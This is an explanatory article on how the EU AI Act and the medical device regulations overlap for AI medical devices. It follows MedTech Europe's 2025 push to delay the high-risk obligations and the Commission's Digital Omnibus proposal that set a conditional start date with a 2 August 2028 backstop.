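# MedTech Europe's calls to delay the EU AI Act for medical devices and the 2025 Digital Omnibus

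## Why AI medical devices fall under two sets of EU rules

In the European Union, a medical device that uses artificial intelligence falls under both device law and the AI Act. Device law consists of the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which followed a year later and covers tests on samples such as blood. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The stage that matters most to device makers was due on 2 August 2027. In August 2025 their trade association, MedTech Europe, published *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (2025), which asked for two more years. That November the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a conditional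 delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then set the date at 2 August 2028.

MedTech Europe represents makers of medical devices, diagnostics and digital health products, some 38,000 business entities by its own count. About 90% of the industry's companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules. Members that sell AI products would have to comply with the AI Act as well as the device laws, which many are still adapting to.

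### Certification under device law

Some AI programs read CT scans or mammograms and mark suspected tumours so that a radiologist can look again. The main guide to how the two laws treat such a program is MDCG (2025), a question-and-answer document numbered MDCG 2025-6 / AIB 2025-1. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of member-state representatives, endorsed it in June 2025. It is not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law, but manufacturers and certifiers have little else to work from.

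Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device even without hardware. The maker of the tumour program therefore has to place it in one of the MDR's four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) according to its intended purpose and inherent risks. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, diagnostic imaging software needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to check products before they go on sale. Ordinary class I software doesn't need one, so the tumour program belongs in class IIa or higher.

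The maker must then show that the product meets the law through a conformity assessment. The notified body audits the company's quality management system, carries out inspections and reviews the technical documentation, which covers the software's architecture, data processing and risk management. For classes IIa and IIb, it reviews the file of a representative device rather than every file in the catalogue. The maker must also provide clinical evidence that the software gives accurate and clinically relevant results for its intended patients. The company may affix the CE marking and sell the product only after meeting these requirements.

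According to the MDCG, the device laws deal with the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems." That gap is the official reason for a second set of rules.

### What makes a device high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(1) decides which products are among them. In its original wording, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the rule has two conditions:

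1. The AI system is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I.
2. Under that law, the product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

*Annex I*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the MDR and the IVDR as points 11 and 12 of Section A. The tumour program meets both conditions because it is itself a medical device and a notified body has to assess it. If the company built the same code into a scanner, the first condition could depend on whether the code was a safety component, meaning that it served a safety function or that its failure would endanger someone's health. It would be hard to argue that a detection function that can miss a cancer falls outside that definition.

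A device's MDR class determines whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, but high-risk status under the AI Act does not push a device into a higher MDR class. For medical devices, "high-risk" mostly means that an outside body, called a notified body, has to review the product. AI devices in class IIa are therefore high-risk under the AI Act, even though the Commission describes that class as "low to medium risk". So are AI devices in class I, the lowest class, if they are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments.

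A device falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category if its manufacturer can declare conformity on its own. The MDCG lists the remaining class I devices under the MDR and non-sterile class A devices, the lowest class, under the IVDR. Tumour software that a hospital writes and uses only in-house is also outside the category, provided the hospital meets the MDR's conditions for such devices. Two identical programs could therefore be treated differently because only one is for sale. The two committees promised further guidance on in-house AI because of its "inherent possible risks". Some AI Act rules still apply outside the high-risk category, including the bans on certain practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

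The law firm Osborne Clarke disputes the class I exemption. In *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, it argues that makers of class I software cannot use self-certification to avoid high-risk status, because neither device law contains the standard EU module for it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment as a draft until 23 July 2026. The wording of Article 6(1) seems to support the MDCG's view, because it applies only to products that must undergo a third-party assessment, and the MDR does not require one for an ordinary class I device. The exemption is narrow in any case, since most AI devices are in class IIa or above, or in class B or above under the IVDR.

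### Which requirements overlap and which are new

A high-risk device has to meet the AI Act's requirements in full as well as those of the MDR or IVDR. The table compares the main requirements, following the MDCG.

| Subject | MDR and IVDR | AI Act | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous process over the device's whole life | The same kind of process, extended to fundamental rights, data bias and robustness | Overlap |
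| Technical documentation | Design, software architecture, data processing, risk management | Also data governance, performance tests and the computing resources used for training | Overlap |
| Post-market monitoring | Surveillance, incident reports, corrective action | Lifetime monitoring plan, including interaction with other AI systems | Overlap |
| Data governance and bias | Robust clinical data, representative of the intended use | Quality rules for training, validation and testing data; duty to look for bias and correct it | Mostly new |
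| Logging | Identifiers that trace the product through the supply chain | Automatic record of events while the system runs | New |
| Human oversight | General duty to design for safe use | Specific duty to design the system so that people can supervise it and step in | Mostly new |

Where the laws overlap, Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets the maker add the new material to its existing files and procedures, and the MDCG strongly encourages this. The tumour program's risk file will already cover missed tumours and false alarms. To satisfy the AI Act, the company would add, for example, an analysis of whether the program misses tumours more often in one group of patients. It draws up a single set of technical documentation for both laws, and it can extend its existing quality management system to cover the thirteen or more aspects the AI Act lists. Monitoring after sale changes a little more,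 because hospitals that use the software have to watch how it performs and, where relevant, report back to the maker. The maker has to check for problems when the program interacts with other AI systems.

The European Union's lawmakers wrote in 2026 that the AI Act complements the device laws "without duplicating them". MedTech Europe had argued in 2025 that general AI standards for risk management might conflict with the ones device makers already follow. Allowing companies to keep one file does not resolve that concern, because a company would still have to do the work twice if the two standards prescribed different methods.

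The AI Act's largest addition to device law is data governance. Device law mainly concerns evidence that the finished product works, while Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to develop it. This includes training data (used to fit the model), validation data (used to tune it) and testing data (used for an independent check at the end). All of it must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If the tumour program learned from scans that included few younger women, a clinical study could still report good average accuracy, but the AI Act would require the maker to examine the training set for that kind of imbalance and take measures against it. To find such biases, the maker may, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, process sensitive personal data such as patients' ethnicity. The two laws partly overlap here, because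 the MDCG reads the MDR as also requiring training data that represent the intended patients.

Traceability also means different things in the two laws. Under the MDR, a unique identifier shows where a device came from and where it went. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, the software must automatically record events as it runs. If radiologists at one hospital noticed that the software had started missing small tumours, the logs would help the manufacturer find out when the change began and whether a gap in the training data caused it.

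To allow human oversight, the maker must build in limits that the system cannot override and keep the system responsive to its operator. It must also explain the system well enough that a radiologist, for example, can interpret a mark on a scan and know when to distrust it. The MDCG treats oversight as a form of risk control, so device makers can handle it within a process they already know. But more intervention is not always safer, and the committees warn against software that would let a person endanger a patient by interrupting a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical moment.

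Frequent updates to AI software raise a further difficulty. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", a concept that does not match the MDR's tests for significant changes. If the software continues to learn after sale, the manufacturer can describe the expected changes in advance and have the notified body assess them with the original product. Changes within that plan do not trigger a new assessment under either law.

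### What standards and notified bodies do for a manufacturer

The AI Act states its requirements in broad terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify how many scans, from how many hospitals, would be enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them. Once it has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product which follows the standard meets the matching requirement. Showing that it followed a standard is far easier for a company than showing that its own procedure was good enough. In June 2025 a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was still working on the standard for data and bias.

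Standards are voluntary, so a product can be legal when no standard exists, but it must still meet the requirement. The tumour program's maker would have to work out its own method of testing for bias, justify it in the technical documentation and persuade a notified body that also has no agreed standard to judge it by. Another notified body might want something else, and a standard published a year later might make part of the work useless. The Commission can fill a gap by adopting its own technical rules, called "common specifications".

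A missing notified body is a harder obstacle, because a device in class IIa or above cannot get the CE marking without one. The notified body that examines the tumour program under the MDR checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, so such products need no second certification, and the MDR's sampling rules continue to apply. Besides designating the body under the MDR, the authorities must establish that it meets certain AI Act requirements for notified bodies. According to the European Commission, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR by December 2025, but it was uncertain how many would take on AI work. MedTech Europe argued for a delay largely because the standards were late and it feared a shortage of these bodies.

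### Section A and Section B

AI medical devices fall under two sets of rules because EU legislators listed the medical device laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act applies directly to products covered by Section A, alongside the product law. Only a few of its articles apply to products covered by Section B, which includes the civil aviation laws. The requirements for high-risk AI are to be added to the Section B laws later, so that a manufacturer would find all the requirements in the product law.

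In *AI based medical devices*, the German lawyers Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau (2026) conclude that essentially only the MDR would apply to most devices if it were moved into Section B, as the Commission proposed in December 2025. How much protection would be lost depends on what legislators then add to the product law, and when. Until they add equivalent rules, a Section B product has no binding counterpart to the AI Act's requirements on training data or logging.

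### The original timetable

The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, when the high-risk obligations were to start covering the uses in Annex III, a separate list that includes hiring and credit scoring. AI in products had a year longer, because the original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applied Article 6(1) and the obligations that follow from it from 2 August 2027. Article 6(1) is the provision that makes a medical device high-risk, so the tumour program would not have been a high-risk system before that date, and its maker could have redesigned it until then without triggering the high-risk obligations.

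Products already in use in hospitals would have to meet the new obligations only if the maker significantly changed their design on or after 2 August 2027. Existing models still on sale had less protection, because the MDCG took "placing on the market" to refer to each individual product and not to a type of product. On that reading, a company would have had to bring even an unchanged program into line with the AI Act to keep selling it after the deadline.

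## MedTech Europe's 2025 case for waiting until August 2029

Two years before that deadline, MedTech Europe asked the EU to delay applying the AI Act to systems under the MDR and IVDR until 2 August 2029. The new date first appeared in its press release of 1 August 2025, *One year of AI Act* (2025). Its position paper of 20 August gave fuller reasons and asked for the extension to be in place before the end of 2025. On 14 October the association responded to the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus. MedTech Europe (2025) says it based that response on the August paper.

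The year-end deadline was hardly realistic. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, had set the date of 2 August 2027 in law, and only they could change it. The Commission could propose another date, but Parliament and the Council would have had to agree on it within about four months of the August paper.

Besides the delay, the association made five requests concerning the AI Act, including a clear way to designate notified bodies and an exemption for clinical studies. It also expected the Commission to spend the two years supporting the work on standards and building capacity in notified bodies and national authorities. It did not explain why that work would take two years.

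### The campaign to "stop the clock"

Large companies from many industries had made a similar request a month earlier. In an open letter published on 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes covers the high-risk obligations due from August 2026 and the rules for general-purpose AI models. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the health-technology company Philips among the signatories.

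Other groups took different positions. The German medical technology association asked for at least 24 more months in BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), an October position paper. In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, small technology firms asked the Commission not to enforce the high-risk obligations before August 2027, and in any case not until six months after the standards and guidance were fully in place. Academics and civil society groups opposed any delay in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025).

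The Commission rejected a delay the day after the chief executives' letter. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said the legislators had fixed the deadlines in law and the Commission's job was to enforce them. He also mentioned a simplification package planned for later that year.

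A journalist then asked Regnier about a Politico interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. According to the journalist, she had said that the standards would be ready the next month, that the Commission would then decide on a pause, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist objected that nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026. Regnier gave no timetable and said they would be ready "when they will be ready".

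In September, Commission official Yvo Volman told a parliamentary committee that the Commission was not considering an "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). His wording did not rule out a narrower delay.

### Late standards

In August 2025 MedTech Europe expected the harmonised standards only in 2026, too late for manufacturers to put them into practice by August 2027. The record supports this complaint better than any other in its paper. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

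In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work of their joint AI committee, JTC 21. If a draft did well in the public consultation, the members could skip the usual formal vote. The committee would address any remaining comments in a second edition, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Manufacturers would get the standards earlier but might have to adapt to the second edition soon after.

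The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard could not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission had reviewed it against the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The other standards were still in development that month.

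Under the original timetable, device makers would have had less than ten months to apply the first standard and less time still for the rest. Virkkunen reportedly thought they needed a year. MedTech Europe's forecast turned out to be slightly optimistic.

EN 18286 gives the maker of the tumour program an agreed way to organise its procedures, but the company still has no harmonised standard for its hardest question, whether its training scans are representative. It has to collect those scans early in development, so a late standard could force it to gather new data and retrain the program. EN 18286 is also a general standard for all sectors, while MedTech Europe had wanted AI standards to follow the international ones that device makers know, such as ISO 13485 for quality systems.

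Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, took a milder view of the problem. It wrote in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2025) that the absence of standards "may not be insurmountable", because the legal framework also takes account of the state of the art. It still expected compliance problems and extra costs for manufacturers and its own members.

### Notified bodies and the authorities that designate them

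A shortage of notified bodies could have kept products off the market altogether. MedTech Europe cited reports that few of the bodies working under the device laws planned to seek designation under the AI Act, but gave no figure. It also complained that regulators disagreed about how designation should work.

Team-NB described two routes. A notified body could apply for full designation under the AI Act, which the association expected to take considerable time. Or the authorities could extend the body's existing designation under device law by adding the AI Act's requirements to its software codes, the categories that show which technologies it may assess. Team-NB preferred this quicker route and thought Article 43(3) of the Act allowed it, but had noticed "with increasing concern" that some participants in the discussions wanted to rule it out. MedTech Europe changed its own request slightly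 during August, from new AI-specific codes in the press release to the existing codes in the position paper.

A lack of expertise does not seem to have been the main problem. BVMed reported in October 2025 that almost all of the 51 notified bodies under the MDR already held the codes for medical software. Team-NB's members had assessed AI in medical devices for years and expected "a smooth building of capacities" for the new law. MedTech Europe cited Team-NB's warning of a shortage but left out this more confident forecast. However, Team-NB has an interest in presenting its members as ready, since they are paid for assessments.

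Its members would also have more to do for each product. They may need to inspect the manufacturer's training and testing data, run their own tests and, if that is not enough, examine the source code. Team-NB warned that giving an outside body secure and lawful access to patient data could be too demanding for both sides. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that Team-NB also worried that notified bodies would need many more specialists if the qualification rules became too detailed.

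The more immediate obstacle was delay by member states. Both routes depend on national law, so a country has to pass legislation and name an authority before that authority can designate notified bodies. On 1 August 2025, MedTech Europe predicted that a number of member states would miss the next day's deadline for naming authorities. Team-NB had seen the same delays in April. Marco Caproni of TÜV SÜD, a large German notified body, said in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* that notified bodies were training staff and writing procedures while they waited for countries to announce the authorities they would deal with.

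A delay in one country's parliament could therefore delay a manufacturer's sales. If the notified body that knows the tumour program is in a country without an authority, the company has to wait or take its file to a body elsewhere, which would need time to learn the product and might have its own queue.

National governance was still a problem in 2026. European Parliament Research lists it, along with the missing standards, among the difficulties that the 2026 amendment was meant to address. It is unclear how many notified bodies could assess devices under the AI Act in late 2026, so the predicted shortage remains unconfirmed.

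### Guidance on updates and definitions

MedTech Europe's complaint about missing guidance needs some qualification, because the MDCG had published guidance two months before the position paper. The association objected that this guidance was not binding and left important terms open.

Its main example was the mismatch between a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and a "significant change" under device law. If the maker of the tumour program retrained it in a way that nobody had approved in advance, one notified body might require a new conformity assessment while another allowed a competitor's similar update without one. The company might then hold back an improvement to avoid the cost of finding out whether it needed a new assessment.

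Team-NB pointed out that recital 177 of the AI Act, one of its introductory explanations, lets readers treat the two terms as equivalent. But the device laws do not formally define "significant change", and manufacturers and regulators had argued about it before the Act. Team-NB therefore hoped that guidance on the Act would settle both questions.

The definition of an "AI system" raised similar doubts. Team-NB welcomed the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition but asked for examples from individual sectors. It feared that without them, the definition could be applied to older rule-based software that few people would call AI, and more products would need an assessment. The guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in July 2026, so the association had reason to doubt that everything would be ready in time.

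### Devices in clinical studies

The maker may have to test the tumour program on patients before selling it. Under the MDR, a product in a clinical investigation is an "investigational device", which needs no CE marking and does not count as placed on the market. The AI Act has no such category. It applies to systems that companies place on the market or put into service, and it excludes research, testing and development. BVMed thought it was still unclear how the two laws fit together.

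MedTech Europe feared that an authority could treat a device in a study as "placed on the market" or "put into service" under the AI Act, even though it counts as neither under the MDR. The manufacturer would then have to meet all the high-risk obligations before starting the study, although it needs the study's results to get the product certified. The MDCG had considered this conflict in its June 2025 guidance, but BVMed found the answer insufficient.

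Article 60 of the original Act set rules for testing AI in real-world conditions, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's November 2025 proposal would extend those rules to products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices.

This is a good reason to amend the Act but a weak one for postponing it, because companies would face the same question in August 2029 if the wording stayed the same. A clear exemption, which MedTech Europe also requested, would have solved the problem under either date.

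### Four earlier extensions

According to MedTech Europe, the EU had already extended the MDR and IVDR deadlines four times, largely because authorities were slow to designate notified bodies. The association warned that the AI Act could run into the same bottleneck. It also argued that companies still moving to the MDR and IVDR could not easily take on another large law.

The first argument is about staff time. The employees who would write the tumour program's bias analysis may still be bringing the company's older products under the MDR, and the notified body may need the same reviewers for both jobs. This would be hardest for a small company. MedTech Europe did not say how much of the earlier transition remained, so it is hard to judge how much two more years would help.

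The cause of the delays determines whether the extensions prove that the original deadlines were unrealistic. If designation was slow, manufacturers could have prepared perfectly and still had nobody to certify their products. Manufacturers also depend on governments under the AI Act, since they cannot make a government name an authority. But the AI Act starts from a better position than the device laws did, because dozens of notified bodies already know medical software. Under the quicker route, the authorities would only have to widen what those bodies may do.

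Extensions may also weaken preparation. After four of them, a company might sensibly expect a fifth and put off the expense, while a competitor that had prepared on time would gain little from it. This is plausible, but the associations' papers contain no evidence on how companies behaved after each extension. BVMed, which drew the same lesson from the MDR, offered none either.

CEN and CENELEC missed both of their 2025 dates for the AI standards while the AI Act's own deadlines stood unchanged, so fixed deadlines did not produce standards on time. But the two bodies also agreed to skip the formal vote while those deadlines were in place, before the Commission had proposed any delay. The deadlines seem to have sped up the work, but not enough to finish it.

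### Patient safety during a delay

MedTech Europe argued that patients would remain protected until 2029 because the device laws would still govern the safety and performance of AI products, "as it is already happening today". This argument has some merit, since the tumour program could not go on sale in 2028 without clinical evidence and a review by a notified body, whether or not the AI Act applied.

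Two European federations, one of national medical associations (CPME) and one of hospital organisations (HOPE), doubt that this is enough. In their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (March 2026), they argued that legislators had not designed the device laws for adaptive, data-driven systems. They thought those laws did not explicitly address risks such as biased or unrepresentative data and performance that declines over time. A program that passed its clinical study can still get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat a different group of patients.

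In Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), three legal scholars argue that many of the risks arise when clinicians use a product, long after its approval. The AI Act therefore places duties on hospitals too, including monitoring and staff training, whereas device law deals mainly with manufacturers. A radiologist who has come to trust the tumour program may look less carefully at the scans it leaves unmarked. A joint letter of July 2026 (CPME, 2026) lists safeguards against this "automation bias" among the protections that patients would lose without the AI Act.

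These critics were writing about a different plan, the proposed move of medical devices to Section B. A postponement is less drastic because the obligations stay in the law and have a starting date, but under either plan they would not protect a patient whose scan is read in 2028.

A delay mainly affects products sold or redesigned between 2027 and 2029, because the AI Act largely exempts software already in use. For those products, device law partly covers training data, so a delay leaves a smaller gap there than in automatic logging and hospitals' duties.

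Keeping the 2027 date could also have harmed patients. BVMed warned that established, safe devices might disappear from the European market if the certification system was not working in time. The industry did not estimate how many devices would disappear, and the critics did not estimate how many injuries the AI Act would prevent.

The case for waiting is strongest for duties that a manufacturer cannot fulfil without a notified body, and much weaker for some others. A hospital can teach its radiologists to question the program's marks without waiting for a standard, and a manufacturer can start recording how its software behaves. MedTech Europe asked to postpone these duties too.

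## How the Commission tied the start date to standards, and how MedTech Europe answered

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk obligations, less than five months after its spokesperson had ruled out a delay. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would postpone all of these obligations together, including those that hospitals and manufacturers could have met without a standard. The obligations for AI in products would start 12 months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest.

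### From the decision to the start date

The proposal adds a new point (d) to Article 113 of the AI Act, the article that sets the application dates. It covers the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that make them and the organisations that use them. The start date would follow from three steps:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available.
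2. A transition period runs from that decision. It lasts 12 months for AI in products, including medical devices, and 6 months for the uses in Annex III.
3. If there is no decision, or if the transition period would end after the backstop date, the obligations start on the backstop date. This is 2 August 2028 for products and 2 December 2027 for Annex III.

The proposal does not define "adequate". According to a recital, the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have waited for the complete set of standards, or decided that guidelines were enough while CEN and CENELEC were still drafting. It had no deadline for the decision and no duty to consult the member states, the AI Board or industry. It would also have been judging its own work, because it writes the guidelines and common specifications.

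The list does not include notified bodies, although the Commission gave their late designation as one of its reasons for a delay. It could therefore have started the 12 months when no notified body could certify the tumour program. The proposal also provides for one decision for the whole economy, so the 12 months could have started for device makers before anyone had written guidance for medical AI.

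The decision would have changed the start date for devices only if the Commission adopted it before 2 August 2027, because the 12 months would otherwise end on or after the backstop date. Device makers could gain at most one year compared with the original timetable, while companies with Annex III systems could gain 16 months.

Another recital would have helped makers of existing products more than the later date. The Commission wanted the exemption for older systems to cover a whole type and model, not just individual copies, as the MDCG had read it. If the company had lawfully sold one copy of the tumour program before the start date, it could keep selling the same version without a new certificate until it significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities would still have to comply by 2 August 2030, and it is unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public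 authority. Each month of delay would therefore let more products onto the market that may never have to meet the obligations, although AI software that its maker often retrains would not keep the exemption for long.

### Why the Commission changed its mind

The Commission's reasons were largely those MedTech Europe had given in August. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal cites the late standards and confirms that many member states had missed the August deadline for naming their authorities, as MedTech Europe had predicted.

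The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and covered the whole digital package. The timetable for the high-risk rules was the most frequent concern. Consumer associations, other NGOs and even some standardisation bodies wanted the work to continue at full speed, because they feared a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

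When the Commission asked a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies what they found hardest about the AI Act, more named uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules (30%) than access to standards, guidance and other tools (18%). Most medical technology companies are small, and delaying the Act does not clarify whether it covers their products.

### The savings estimate and the missing impact assessment

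The Commission expected the whole proposal to save EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million. More than half of that, EUR 222.75 million a year, would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The new timetable would save EUR 68 to 204 million a year.

European Commission staff calculated the timetable figure from an estimate made for the original AI Act, that the high-risk obligations would cost companies at most EUR 100 to 500 million a year, plus about EUR 100 million for verification. They assumed that without harmonised standards this total of EUR 200 to 600 million would be 34% higher, an increase of EUR 68 to 204 million.

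The weak part of the estimate is the 34% average expected cost increase, which comes from a September 2025 survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to apply parts of the Act early. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages reported for this question are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered it. A fifth of the respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, and about 40% could not give a figure. The average is 34% if the companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase, and about 57% if they are left out. The Commission may therefore have underestimated the savings, but with so few answers, none of them specific to medical devices, the true increase could be well outside the 34–57% range.

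The estimate also treats the saving as annual, although the postponement could last at most 12 or 16 months. If the standards were still missing on the backstop date, companies would have to bear the extra cost.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, points out that the Commission's toolbox requires an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. The Commission had a choice here, since MedTech Europe had asked for a fixed date in 2029 and civil society groups had asked for no delay.

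The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted savings but not costs, such as those of companies that had already prepared for the original date. The think tank adds that the Commission could have examined the risk a delay would pose to individuals. The staff document does concede that a later start could delay the protection of fundamental rights, but considers this proportionate because rules that companies could not practically follow would restrict their freedom to do business.

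Its treatment of safety is less convincing. The staff expected no change in safety because the requirements would stay the same. But for the tumour program, an impact assessment should have tried to measure the loss of protection during the delay.

### Notified bodies and testing

Two other parts of the proposal answered requests that MedTech Europe had made in August. The first would let a notified body that wanted to work under both the AI Act and device law submit a single application and go through a single assessment. Bodies already designated under the MDR or IVDR could also use this procedure, applying to the authority responsible under device law. However, the single procedure would be available only where the device law provided for it, so changing the AI Act alone might not be enough.

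The Commission also proposed terms for the disputed quicker route to designation. Existing MDR and IVDR bodies could assess AI devices once the authorities had checked the bodies against certain AI Act requirements, but they would have to apply for full designation under the Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force. If the amendment had entered into force in August 2026, they would have had until February 2028. Commission staff described this as a transitional rule to reduce the risk of a gap in the supply of notified bodies. The proposal sets no deadline for the authorities to answer the applications.

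A new annex lists codes that show which AI systems a notified body may assess. To assess the tumour program, a body would need code AIP 0111, for AI under the MDR, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. MedTech Europe's position paper had asked for the existing device codes instead.

The second change would extend the Act's rules on real-world testing, which require a testing plan, to medical devices. Other EU and national laws on testing would still apply, so a hospital study of the tumour program would have to follow the MDR's rules for clinical investigations. The European Commission also promised to prioritise guidance on how the Act's research exemptions apply to the development of medical devices. It did not propose the explicit exemption for devices in clinical studies that the association had wanted.

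### MedTech Europe's first answer

MedTech Europe responded the next day with *Europe's health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025), a statement on the whole digital package. The association welcomed the single application for notified bodies, the legal route for testing before sale and the conditional start date, but wanted the package "to go further".

MedTech Europe's main complaint about definitions concerned "substantial modification". The Commission had left the term's definition unchanged and planned non-binding guidelines on it, but the association wanted Parliament and the Council to refine the definition in the law itself.

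The association also asked for coherence between the AI Act and the MDR and IVDR. The proposal would make it easier for a notified body to be designated under both the AI Act and the device regulations, but it would leave both in place. MedTech Europe wanted the overlap dealt with before the Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of EU digital law that it expected in 2027.

MedTech Europe also renewed its request for a start date of 2 August 2029, which it thought would better match the readiness of the authorities, notified bodies and standards. The Commission's backstop provided one of the two extra years the association had asked for, and an early decision could shorten that year. The association did not reject the trigger itself, so its position at this point was compatible with a conditional start and a later backstop.

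### Two years after the system is ready

Four months later the association made a different request. In MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), which it submitted in March, it proposed that the obligations should start two years after the system is "formally declared ready". The conditions are stricter than the Commission's:

- the harmonised standards are finished and "fit-for-purpose"
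- all the required guidance is available
- there is clear evidence that notified bodies have enough capacity.

The last condition fills a gap in the Commission's list, because the tumour program cannot go on sale without a notified body. A finished standard alone is therefore a poor reason to start the countdown. MedTech Europe also doubted that a single application form would solve the shortage, because notified bodies would still have to compete with many other sectors for AI specialists. In the same response, it asked the EU to move medical devices to Section B, which would have made the separate designation unnecessary.

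The association wanted the AI Board and a "Stakeholder Forum" to take part formally in assessing readiness. It probably meant the Advisory Forum that the AI Act provides for. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a critical analysis by a civil society organisation, the Commission had still not set up that forum. The association did not propose a backstop or a measure of sufficient capacity, such as a number of designated bodies or a maximum waiting time.

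On definitions the response was more specific than the November statement. It asked lawmakers to align "substantial modification" with the MDCG's existing guidance on significant changes, which manufacturers already use to decide when to involve a notified body. It also wanted them to clarify "safety component", a term with no equivalent in device law. (The response gives the Commission's backstop for Annex III as 2 August 2027. The correct date is 2 December 2027.)

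The two formulas give quite different dates for a product such as the tumour program. The table is based on the assumption that the Commission's decision and the association's declaration of readiness fall on the same day.

| Day of the decision or declaration | Start under the Commission's proposal | Start under MedTech Europe's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2027 | 1 December 2028 |
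| 1 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 (backstop) | 1 December 2029 |
| Never | 2 August 2028 (backstop) | No date |

If the Commission made its decision on 1 December 2027, the 12 months would end on 1 December 2028, but the backstop date comes first, so the manufacturer would have only eight months to apply the new standards. If the Commission made no decision, the manufacturer would still have to comply from the backstop date, without the support that the trigger was supposed to guarantee.

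The two dates would rarely coincide, because MedTech Europe's test is harder to pass. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, expected in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, its reaction to the 2026 agreement on the law, that designation procedures might begin only in early 2027. Notified bodies could hardly have had proven capacity in December 2026, so the first row is unrealistic for MedTech Europe's formula. The formula gives a date earlier than MedTech Europe's previous request of 2 August 2029 only if the declaration comes before 2 August 2027.

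### Would either formula have been predictable?

MedTech Europe wrote in November that "predictability is essential" for its industry. Two law firms doubted that the Commission's trigger offered it. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) asked whether the obligations would start in 2027 or 2028 and concluded that device makers would have to plan for every scenario. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) noted that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, or whether the proposal would pass, and advised clients to keep preparing.

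According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's data protection authorities raised a similar concern in their joint opinion, questioning whether a moveable deadline undermines legal certainty. They worried about people's rights as well as companies' plans, and asked legislators to consider limits on the delay.

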